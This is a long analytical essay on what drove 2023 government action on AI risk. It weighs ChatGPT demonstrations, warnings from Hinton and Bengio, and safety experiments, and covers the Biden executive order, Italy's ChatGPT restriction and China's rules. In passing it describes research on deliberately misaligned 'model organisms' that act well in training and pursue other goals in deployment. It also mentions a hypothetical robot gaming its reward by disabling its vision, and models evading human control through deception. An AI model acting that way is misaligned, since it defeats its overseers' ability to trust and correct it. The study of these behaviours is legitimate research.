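# What moved policymakers on AI risk in 2023: famous scientists, ChatGPT or safety experiments

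## The claim about experiments and the events of 2023

AI safety is the research field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. AI alignment is the part of the field that tries to make systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some people in the field believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, but governments paid little attention to that idea for most of the field's history. This changed within months in 2023, when the American president signed an executive order on AI, the British prime minister held an international summit on its dangers, and both governments set up institutes to test advanced models.

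Several things could have moved policymakers in 2023. Officials had seen ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous scientists in the field, had publicly warned that AI might lead to human extinction. Safety researchers had also begun to run experiments on real models, some with worrying results. People who run such experiments tend to believe that the results are what make outsiders take AI safety seriously. The events of 2023 look like a counterexample, because ChatGPT and the scientists got heavy news coverage and the experiments mostly did not.

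Policy attention here means the time, speeches, meetings, money and rules that governments give to a subject. A government can give a risk a lot of attention without agreeing on what the risk is or regulating it well. Legitimacy means that outsiders, here officials or machine learning researchers, treat a subject as serious and the people working on it as competent. The legitimacy claim is that AI safety earned its legitimacy through experimental results.

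Whether AI safety deserved the attention is a separate question. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading arguments for expecting AI systems to seize power do not establish a claim strong enough to imply catastrophe. He cites the British summit as a sign of policy interest that should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. Even if he is right, this does not show what moved policymakers, because governments can act on weak arguments as well as strong ones.

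### Who makes the claim

On 8 March 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out its reasons for doing safety research in *Core views on AI safety*. It gave its motto as "show, don't tell" and explained why it wanted to experiment on the largest models. It argued that if future models turned out to be very dangerous, someone would have to produce "compelling evidence", and that small models probably could not supply it. In the most pessimistic case, where alignment proves unsolvable, Anthropic saw its job as demonstrating that safety techniques fail and sounding the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous systems. Anthropic was describing evidence it might produce later. It did not think the systems then available posed an imminent concern, so in March 2023 it was not offering governments an alarming result of its own.

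Five months later Evan Hubinger and three colleagues at Anthropic gave the fullest version of the argument, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. A model organism, in their sense, is an AI model that researchers deliberately bring to misbehave, for instance to act well during training and pursue a different goal once in use, so that they can study the failure under controlled conditions. Part of their case was scientific. The other part was about coordination, and it goes roughly like this. Safety may one day require large sacrifices from companies and states, such as a pause in building bigger models. The price of such sacrifices rises as the models become more valuable. Companies and states will pay it only if the evidence is undeniable, and for that the field needs demonstrations good enough to convince almost every serious machine learning researcher. Their precedent was the scientific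 consensus on damage to the ozone layer, which made the Montreal Protocol possible. (They name hydrofluorocarbons as the culprit; it was chlorofluorocarbons.)

In August 2023, Hubinger and his colleagues wrote that the field had almost no strong empirical evidence for the risks they considered most serious, in which a model deceives its trainers. They credited Hinton, Bengio and others with making existential risk a topic that machine learning researchers could discuss. They also regretted that nobody had laid the groundwork earlier, because research on deceptive models might then have been ready in time to influence the policy discussions already under way. Since they had every reason to credit experiments, this is good evidence that deception research came too late for those discussions. It is much weaker evidence about other tests that did exist by then, such as whether a model can help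 someone make a weapon or can copy itself to another computer.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways in which a machine learning system might cause accidents, and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot were rewarded for an office free of visible mess, it might switch off its own vision. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, left out scenarios about superintelligent machines because they thought these were unnecessary and likely to make the discussion speculative. They described their problems as "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for each.

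However, they published a research agenda, with no findings of its own. Even so, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which tests three of its definitions against real systems, calls it "a commonly cited taxonomy". If the agenda helped AI safety's standing among machine learning researchers, it did so by describing the problems in their own language and presenting them as open to experiment.

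Other alignment researchers distrusted this whole approach. In early 2023 Lightcone closed the shared offices it ran for alignment researchers in Berkeley. In the discussion of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, said that a "really substantial fraction" of alignment researchers were mainly trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit", which is a different aim from solving the problem. Another researcher guessed that the fraction was 10 to 20 per cent. A researcher at the AI company DeepMind agreed that the description fitted much of his own work, which he defended as good, but said it did not fit DeepMind's safety work as a whole. Someone else counted the 2016 agenda as such an effort.

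Nobody in that quarrel seems to have doubted that research can win standing; they disagreed about whether that was a worthy aim. The exchange is therefore evidence of what researchers intended, but it offers little evidence that the method worked. The audience Habryka had in mind at DeepMind was the researchers' own colleagues, not government ministers. The other texts also contain a plan for winning legitimacy, but none of them reports that the plan had already succeeded with governments.

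### Three versions of the claim

The legitimacy claim runs together at least three different claims, which need names because the evidence treats them very differently.

- The attention version: experiments first won officials' attention.
- The content version: experiments gave that attention its content, meaning what the rules ask for and what the new institutes do, and made it last.
- The researcher version: experiments won over machine learning researchers, whatever they did or didn't do for officials.

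Any one of these versions of the claim can be true while the others are false. A scientist might frighten a minister who has never heard of a safety experiment, and the minister might then found an institute and staff it with people who run such experiments. The attention version would then be false and the content version true. The versions can also be steps in a single process. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes a plan in which experiments persuade researchers, whose agreement then persuades companies and states.

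How much 2023 counts against the claim about experiments also depends on how strong the claim is. A single case in which governments turned to AI risk for some other reason would refute "experiments always come first". One case can also refute "experiments mainly earned AI safety its standing" if it is big enough, and 2023 is, because that was when more than a few governments first took up severe AI risk. One contrary case would only slightly weaken "experiments often help". All this assumes that experiments were absent or had no effect in 2023, and were not just out of public view.

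The claim that experiments moved researchers has the most testimony from the people concerned, but that testimony offers it little support. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, extinction from AI was a taboo subject and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. In *Diary of a Doomer* he describes how the taboo weakened. Interest in alignment surged from 2020 because alignment methods had obvious commercial value. Large language models such as GPT-3 had abilities that took special skill to draw out, and these methods helped get the models to use them. Then, in 2021 and more so in 2022, other AI professors began telling him they were seriously worried about human extinction because the models worked so well.

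Designed safety experiments don't appear in that story. It is one man's recollection, and it includes only colleagues who sought him out. He also initiated the May 2023 statement on extinction, so he has an interest in it being seen as important, but that hardly affects what he says about the years before.

Richard Ngo, who formerly worked at OpenAI, gives only limited support to the idea that safety experiments changed minds. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he recalls that explaining alignment concepts to machine learning researchers was "laborious and unrewarding" before there was compelling empirical evidence. But his evidence is mostly the ordinary behaviour of models that everyone in the field could use, and only some of it came from tests designed to reveal danger. He thinks concepts such as situational awareness, a model's grasp of the fact that it is an AI in training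 or in use, gained ground because they described language models better than the older vocabulary did. He recounts only one conversion, which came through argument. His impression is that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, began to take situational awareness seriously after the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a talk about it.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism, also says that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until recently, but its source for the phrase is again Krueger, so the support is less independent than it looks. Transformer links the later rise in interest to the idea of transformative AI becoming mainstream. It also reports that applications to one training programme for safety researchers grew about twentyfold in three years, though that growth is consistent with almost any explanation.

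### Three candidate causes

*Reputation* is a scientist's standing from earlier work, which leads others to believe a warning they cannot check themselves. Hinton and Bengio had unusually strong reputations, having shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work behind modern AI.

*Visible capability* is what people can see an AI product do by using it, without relying on a study or report. ChatGPT is the obvious example. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of 884 posts on the forum LessWrong from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, starts from the premise that ChatGPT and GPT-4 turned advanced AI from a theoretical concern into something the public could use. That may well be true, but we can't learn how this affected officials from posts on a forum for people already interested in AI risk.

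A *safety experiment* is a designed test, with a reported result, of whether a model can do harm or behaves against its makers' intentions. Red-teaming, in which experts look for a model's dangers by trying to get it to assist with harm or behave harmfully, counts if the team reports its findings.

These causes are easy to confuse. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Suppose a minister tries ChatGPT, is astonished, and asks for a briefing on AI risk. Anthropic reports that people in AI safety often debate whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and thinks that it was. Even so, on the definitions above, the cause of the minister's interest is visible capability, because the minister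 saw a product work and was not shown a test result about danger. A looser definition would count ChatGPT itself as support for the legitimacy claim, and then almost nothing that happened in 2023 could count against that claim.

An experiment could also influence policymakers indirectly. If one had changed Hinton's mind, and Hinton had then changed a prime minister's, the experiment would have influenced the prime minister through Hinton's reputation. So we need to know what a scientist was reacting to, as well as whether officials listened.

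### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, together with an account of its safety testing.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the pause letter, which asks for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4.
- 31 March 2023: Italy's data protection authority announces a block on ChatGPT.
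- 11 April 2023: China's internet regulator publishes draft rules for generative AI.
- 1 May 2023: The New York Times reports that Hinton has left Google and is warning about AI.
- 4 May 2023: The heads of four AI companies meet Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- 24 May 2023: Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
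- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publishes the extinction statement, one sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 7 June 2023: Sunak's government announces a summit on AI safety.
- 14 June 2023: The European Parliament adopts its position on the EU's AI Act.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies give the White House voluntary commitments, including one on safety testing.
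- 26 October 2023: Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which his successor revokes in January 2025.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park.

### Reading causes off a calendar

A list like this does not by itself explain why policymakers acted, though it is easily read that way. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that a state could serve its own interest by halting work on superintelligence, if it considers losing control of the technology bad enough. To show that governments are coming round to this view, they cite the pause letter, the extinction statement and some opinion polls from 2023. They concede that concern does not always become policy, but write that in this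 case the expert warnings "triggered rapid political action", by which they mean the executive order, the summit and the new institutes.

The only support for "triggered" is that the government actions came after the warnings. Roussel and colleagues quote no official who says the warnings were decisive, and they do not consider ChatGPT as a rival cause, though every government action on their list came after ChatGPT too. (Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) They may still be right, but their hope for a halt depends partly on the claim that warnings moved governments. If governments acted in 2023 because officials could try ChatGPT for themselves, another round of warnings from scientists might have much less effect.

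John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) sets out a standard account in political science of how subjects get onto a government's agenda. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a crisis or other striking event. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power wants them. In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and organised interests determine what leaders think is worth their time. When the streams meet, a window opens, usually briefly, and people with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem of the day. On this account, a policy may have a different cause in each stream. ChatGPT could have opened the window, and specialists could then have used it to advance a long-prepared scheme for testing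 models. That would fit the content version of the legitimacy claim but contradict the attention version. The model is loose enough to fit almost any outcome in hindsight, so it is more useful for sorting causes than for proving them.

Tests of whether evidence proves an explanation vary in how hard they are to pass. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes hoop tests from smoking-gun tests. A true explanation has to pass a hoop test, but false ones may pass it as well. A false explanation would almost never pass a smoking-gun test, though a true one may fail it.

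The order of events is a hoop test, which can rule out a proposed cause but does little to confirm one, as the "triggered" example shows. Italy moved against ChatGPT two months before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot be the reason. Ruling out a cause this way still needs some care, because the date on a document is often weeks later than the decision behind it, and officials sometimes know of a letter or a test before the public does.

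Officials' own accounts come closest to direct proof of what influenced them, especially when they describe a particular briefing and what they did next. They are also probably the only record of experiments that researchers showed to a few people in private, so a history based on newspapers will undercount such experiments and overcount open letters. But politicians speak to an audience and remember selectively, and they may credit a warning from leading scientists over their own use of a chatbot because it makes a better story.

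The wording of a policy bears mostly on the content version of the claim. Executive Order 14110 required developers to share safety test results with the federal government, so its drafters evidently thought such tests worth requiring. This does not show that any test result moved them to write the order. A testing requirement may equally have come from the existing practice of a company or of another industry.

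Comparing cases can separate causes that arrived together in Washington and London. A cause was not necessary in a country whose government acted without it, and it was not sufficient on its own if it was present in another year and governments did not act. But there are few cases, and they differ in many ways. For example, the Chinese and Italian governments had reasons for regulating chatbots that had nothing to do with extinction.

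Controlled studies avoid that problem by randomly assigning people to see, for example, a scientist's warning, a test result or neither, and then comparing their answers. Differences too large to be chance must come from the material. These studies are the best evidence on what can persuade a legislator or a voter, but they cannot establish what persuaded a particular prime minister in May 2023, who heard many messages at once, from people he knew, with an election coming.

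## ChatGPT in the Oval Office and the American executive order

President Biden also heard many messages about AI in the spring of 2023, but his staff have described one of them in detail. Arati Prabhakar, his chief science adviser and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Wired how she and her colleagues showed him ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office. Biden had recently given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts and joked at the ceremony that New Jersey v. Delaware, a Supreme Court case about rights to the Delaware River, gave his home state of Delaware a claim to the New Jersey singer. The staff asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, and an answer addressed to "kiddo" began to appear immediately. They then asked for a Supreme Court brief, which came out as formal legal analysis, and for a song about the case in Springsteen's style.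 They also generated a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's desk.

According to Prabhakar, Biden said he couldn't believe ChatGPT could do that. He had known about AI before, but now he had direct experience of it, and his staff could then explain how such models work. When Wired's interviewer asked which issues engaged the president most after the demonstration, Prabhakar didn't pick one. "The main thing that changed in that period was his sense of urgency," she said. She didn't say that the demonstration caused the change, and a good deal else happened in the same period.

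Wired dates the demonstration to March 2023, while Diamond's CNN report from that June, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, dates it to early April. The medal ceremony was on 21 March, so the two dates can't be more than a few weeks apart. Either way, it came before the news on 1 May that Hinton had left Google and well before the extinction statement of 30 May, so neither event can explain the demonstration. The pause letter is harder to rule out by date because it came out at about the same time, but none of the officials who later explained the White House's AI work to reporters seems to have mentioned it.

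The White House was already interested in AI before the demonstration. Diamond reports that Biden ended the meeting, which also dealt with cybersecurity and jobs, by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority, as had been clear in the West Wing for weeks. On 4 April Biden's council of outside science advisers discussed AI with him in private (Ambrose, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, 2023). When a reporter asked him that day whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be" (Biden, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, 2023). The aides who showed him ChatGPT were already convinced that AI mattered, so we need to know what had convinced them.

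Most people close to these events credit ChatGPT. Several of Diamond's sources had advised the White House on AI and had worried that it was paying the subject too little attention, but they thought this had changed by June. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee said their answers would have been very different six months earlier. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in Prabhakar's office until the summer of 2022, said that ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear". Specialists already had these concerns, he said, and once the public shared them, Congress and the White House "went into high gear". In *Biden's legacy on AI policy* (Shivaram, 2024), Alondra Nelson, who had led the same office before Prabhakar, said that the administration came under pressure after ChatGPT appeared and that it moved fast.

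This compares one administration before and after ChatGPT, so it is better evidence than a sequence of dates alone. However, the administration also changed chiefs of staff around the same time. Jeff Zients took the job in February 2023, and a senior official told Diamond that he was an "accelerator" of the work on AI.

ChatGPT seems to have had two separate effects. Prabhakar describes what happens when a politician sees the product work. Nelson and Venkatasubramanian describe pressure from a public that had already seen it work, which would have reached the White House even if Biden had never watched a demonstration.

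### Critics of social media, then the companies

Biden and Zients put Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, in charge of developing an AI strategy. Reed had previously fought with social media companies. He worked from 2015 to 2020 with Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, according to the group's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. He had also co-written an essay calling for an end to social media companies' legal immunity for what users post.

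In spring 2023 Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that Reed had helped to set up. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile for which Reed gave two interviews, describes the meeting. The visitors argued that social media companies had long used AI to manipulate people's attention. They said that tools like ChatGPT would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code instantly and imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. One participant remembered Tristan Harris saying that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Reed said the meeting "hardened" his existing view that generative AI would shake American life. He came away thinking that people might no longer be able to tell what was real.

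In a talk that March, Tristan Harris had made a more frightening case, saying that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. He may have told Reed the same, but neither Reed nor the anonymous participant mentioned it to Politico.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and Biden dropped in. The meeting came three days after the news about Hinton, but one of that size probably took longer to arrange. The White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values in its readout. The discussion focused on the need for more openness from companies about their systems, ways to evaluate whether the systems are safe, and protection of the systems against attack. Politico reports that officials told the companies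 to come back in a month with ideas for rules.

Biden then wanted to hear from people outside the industry. On 20 June he met eight experts in San Francisco, including Tristan Harris, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Joy Buolamwini, and Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Neither Hinton nor Bengio was there. The Los Angeles Times noted in *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* (2023) that the guests included some of the technology industry's loudest critics. However, Biden had spent part of the previous day at a fundraiser co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI.

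Tristan Harris described the meeting to Kelly (2023), in *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*. The group talked about discrimination, faulty face recognition and the hope of new cancer drugs. They also talked a lot about "truth, trust and democracy", which Harris focused on with Biden. His examples were a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft and a fake photograph of a bombed Pentagon. The group did not discuss specific proposals for regulation. Reed had earlier ties to the organisations of two of the eight guests, Harris and Steyer, who had both made their names criticising social media. If anyone's reputation helped to move this White House, it was more likely theirs than that of the famous AI scientists.

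In July seven companies made voluntary commitments, which Reed's office had drafted with them. Ben Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI in June 2023, described the contents a year later in the Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview*. The companies agreed to have independent red teams test their systems before release for security threats and social harms such as bias. They also agreed to publish reports on their systems, an idea Buchanan credited to civil society groups, and to develop watermarks for AI-generated content. They made these promises to the public and didn't have to send their results to the government first. Some critics called the commitments toothless. Officials told Politico that this was what they could get in a month.

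Barack Obama also helped. According to *Mission Impossible Biden Deepfakes and Barack Obama Inspired New White House AI* (2023), NBC reported that his team contacted senior Biden staff about a dozen times over five months and that he had a key role in the voluntary scheme.

The way the companies' commitments were drafted gives some support to the view that existing safety testing shaped their content, whether or not any particular result had alarmed anyone in the White House. The White House asked companies to suggest rules for themselves, and at least some of them already tested their models for dangers before release. OpenAI had published an account of such testing with GPT-4 in March. Companies that already did this would naturally suggest red-teaming.

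### Faked images, cloned voices and a Tom Cruise film

Officials explained the president's own interest in AI by telling stories about fakes. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" (Boak and O'Brien, *Biden signing new AI order*, 2023). Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, read some bad AI poetry and heard how three seconds of a person's voice could become an entire fake conversation. At the signing ceremony on 30 October, Biden described watching a fake of himself and wondering, "When the hell did I say that?" (*Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023).

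The audience laughed at this story, but Buchanan recalled that Biden had told it before in the Oval Office, saying that he could not tell the difference and that seeing the fake had been "a catalyzing thing". Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling and watermarking AI content, and that he wanted to protect older people from callers who use a cloned voice to pose as a relative.

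Tristan Harris's group gave Reed the three-second figure in the spring, Reed repeated it to the Associated Press, and Biden used it in his speech. Biden could have picked it up elsewhere, but it looks as if the campaigners' briefing reached him with the figure intact. The campaigners were describing something AI products could do or soon would do, which is visible capability, or a report of it, rather than a safety experiment.

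The best-known explanation for the order, that a film prompted it, deserves the least weight. Reed and Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Reed said that, whether or not Biden had been concerned already, he "saw plenty more to worry about" on the screen. Hagy and Jones (2023) reported this under the headline *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, though they also point out that the order was months in the making and that Biden was alarmed before he saw the film. The dates weaken the headline further, because the film premiered on 12 July and officials had told Diamond in June that they were preparing executive orders. The film may have made Biden more worried about AI escaping control, but it can't be why the White House started work.

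### What the order contained

Biden went through the final text of the order with his aides on 26 October, in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70, and signed it four days later. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the full order in the Federal Register, opens with a statement of purpose that lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security, and then sets out eight principles.

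| Principle | Main concerns and aims |
| --- | --- |
| Safety and security | Testing before use; risks in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; labels for AI-generated content |
| Innovation and competition | Research, training, foreign talent, intellectual property, the power of dominant firms |
| Workers | Job losses, surveillance at work, collective bargaining |
| Equity and civil rights | Discrimination in hiring, housing, healthcare and justice |
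| Consumers | Fraud, bias and mistakes in fields such as medicine and finance |
| Privacy and civil liberties | Collection and exposure of personal data |
| The government's own use of AI | Recruiting specialists, training staff, modernising systems |
| Leadership abroad | Common approaches with allies, and safety principles shared even with competitors |

Only the first principle bears directly on severe risk, and it also covers labelling. Neither the statement of purpose nor the principles mention extinction. But the first principle came with the strongest powers. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law for wartime and other emergencies, to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about them and share safety test results. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example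 by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or making it possible to evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

That last example is close to what alignment researchers worry about most, and the stories about fakes and scams don't explain why it was included. Someone who knew those researchers' concerns probably helped draft the order.

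Biden told his audience that companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them, but Buchanan explained that the order only required companies to do the tests and hand over the results, and set no limit on what they could develop. He later said that one chief executive had estimated the work of complying at about one employee's working day per year. The order also led to the creation of an American AI Safety Institute to write testing standards. Buchanan said it was created because the companies had asked for help, since the government knew things about biology that they did not.

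Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. That July his administration published an AI plan focused on keeping a competitive edge over China, as Ghavi and Katsuki (2025) explain in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. AI had not become less impressive in the meantime, and the scientists had not withdrawn their warnings. The duty to report test results ended because the government changed. This counts against the content version's claim that experiments make policy attention last, at least in the United States.

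### Whom and what the insiders named

Biden, Prabhakar, Reed, Zients, Nelson, Venkatasubramanian and Buchanan have all publicly explained how the White House came to act on AI. In the interviews and speeches discussed here, none of them named Hinton, Bengio, the extinction statement or a safety experiment as a reason. Biden did thank the "originators of this technology" at the signing for educating officials, but he was addressing a room full of company representatives, academics and campaigners and did not single out any scientist.

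The one trace of the extinction statement is in Diamond's account, which quotes industry leaders warning of "the risk of extinction from AI", the statement's own wording, and places the warning weeks before the April demonstration. The statement came out almost two months after the demonstration. Diamond was writing in June and had apparently merged several months of news. A reader who took the passage as a chronology would conclude that Biden saw ChatGPT after the warning, and might credit the warning with his interest.

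The officials' silence is evidence, but it has limits. Journalists print only a small part of what people tell them. Officials also had a reason to stress everyday harms, since labour and civil rights groups were pressing the White House to address those harms and Biden needed the groups as allies. Newspaper interviews tend to miss tests shown in private, and one such test appears in the separate history of the order's provisions on biological weapons.

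Reed's interviews are harder to dismiss, because Politico raised the dispute between people worried about present harms and people worried about future catastrophe. Reed said he lost sleep over both. He granted that the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but added that "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". Politico also reports that at a cabinet meeting that summer, members tried ChatGPT and one of them asked it to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do. This was a crude sort of safety test using a publicly available product, and it suggests how ChatGPT may have made officials curious about dangers that experts had studied more carefully.

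Buchanan did once credit laboratory research with changing his mind. In June 2024 he said that a year earlier he would have thought it basically impossible to understand the inner workings of AI models, but that recent results from Anthropic and OpenAI had given him much more hope. However, these results came out months after the order, and they made him more optimistic about safety rather than more alarmed.

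### AI policy before ChatGPT

A serious objection to giving ChatGPT most of the credit is that the administration was making AI policy before its release. Buchanan has insisted that AI had been a priority for the administration since 2021. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 73-page set of principles. That month the government also restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Both policies were substantial, and the export controls had more legal force than most of what followed in 2023.

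Buchanan recounted the history of the controls to Schneider in a late 2025 interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He was one of a small group who joined the White House in 2021 believing that computing power would decide who led in AI. For him the "strongest technical signal" was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. It showed that language models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size increase. GPT-3, released a few months later, gave him more evidence. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, "gave us a lot of rope", and the controls went through after more than a year of argument between agencies. Buchanan was proud that this happened "before the whole world woke up".

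Here, experimental results helped to move policy without a famous chatbot or public alarm. But the experiments were about how capable models would become and did not test whether a model would do harm. The results also persuaded specialists who were already interested, and who then had to persuade everyone else. Buchanan has some interest in telling the story this way, since he worked on the controls and, as he discloses, now advises Anthropic. But he had already argued for the importance of computing power in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, so he did not come to this view in hindsight.

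The objection shows that the administration paid attention to AI before ChatGPT, but not that it paid much attention to severe AI risk. The Blueprint dealt with problems such as unfair lending algorithms and the loss of privacy. The government justified the chip controls by what China might do with the chips, including work on nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and Buchanan says that nobody needed to believe in human-level AI to support the controls. The attention to AI was also limited. When Reed listed technology problems for a new colleague in early 2021, AI came last. Buchanan himself says that few people cared about AI while the world was occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

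The earlier work shaped the order's content more than its timing. The order builds on the Blueprint and on a risk management framework that the government's standards institute published in January 2023. In Kingdon's terms, specialists already had proposals when ChatGPT opened the policy window. Some of them may have been worried about severe risk from the start. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a White House adviser from March 2021 to June 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and these staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some critics consider these ties a conflict of interest.

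People with such views had therefore been in the government for well over a year before ChatGPT was released. In that time the White House put chip controls in place but did not require companies to report safety tests. Part of the reason may be that fewer models were worth testing.

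## Italy, the European Union and China: action on chatbots before the extinction statement

In Washington, ChatGPT, the campaigners and the scientists' warnings all arrived within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. Some authorities elsewhere acted before the extinction statement. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules in April, and two committees of the European Parliament voted on 11 May to put duties on the makers of large models. The news about Hinton came too late to explain the Italian and Chinese actions, and probably the European vote as well, because committees usually settle the text of a long law before they vote on it.

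### Italy's restriction of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. The Garante opened an inquiry after press reports of the bug, according to its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

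On 30 March, Pasquale Stanzione, the president of Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists his four grounds: OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT produced false information about people, and nothing checked that its users were at least 13. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

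The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for lifting the restriction. For example, OpenAI had to let people object to the use of their data and correct false statements about themselves, ask users their age, and pay for an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the conditions concerned dangerous abilities or tests for them. OpenAI met enough of the conditions for the Garante to lift the restriction on 28 April, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on a procedural point, according to PPC Land (2026).

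Scientists' warnings may have played some part in the order. The pause letter is dated 22 March but became public on 29 March, the day before the order. Fortune (2023) described the order's urgency as a sign of a growing panic about AI, of which the letter was a part. Stanzione told Italian state television on 31 March that he had signed the letter, as D'Emilio and O'Brien (2023) report in *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*. He had issued the order alone, using an emergency power, and his colleagues ratified it only on 8 April.

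The order doesn't mention the letter or extinction, but this is weak evidence about Stanzione's motives, because a data protection authority can only act under data protection law and he would have had to give privacy reasons in any case. The start of the inquiry is better evidence, because the authority traces it to the bug, which had nothing to do with the letter. Stanzione's explanation of why he signed also had little to do with extinction. He said that AI developers' ultimate aims were unclear, and that AI would be very dangerous if it impinged on people's self-determination. The letter may have made him act faster, but it probably wasn't his reason for acting.

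The authority's later behaviour supports this reading. In early 2025 it restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had been downloaded millions of times within days (Garante, 2026). It did so without needing a new pause letter. Its complaint about training data would also have applied to GPT-3 in 2020, but it seems to have taken no interest in language models until very many people were using one. "Visible capability" is a slightly awkward name for this cause, since the authority objected to how a popular product treated people's data, not to how capable it was.

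### China's rules for generative AI

China's rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video, received their final signatures on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, finds that they grew out of the Communist Party's long-standing concern with what people publish and read online. A wave of popular face-swap videos brought deepfakes to regulators' attention, so here too officials responded to a visible capability, though in a different product.

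On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for generative AI, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. No official account seems to explain the timing. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but the Chinese company Baidu had unveiled a rival in March. China's deep synthesis rules, which covered the same technology, had been in force for only three months. Regulators rarely write new rules that quickly unless something prompts them, and ChatGPT and its Chinese imitators are the obvious candidates.

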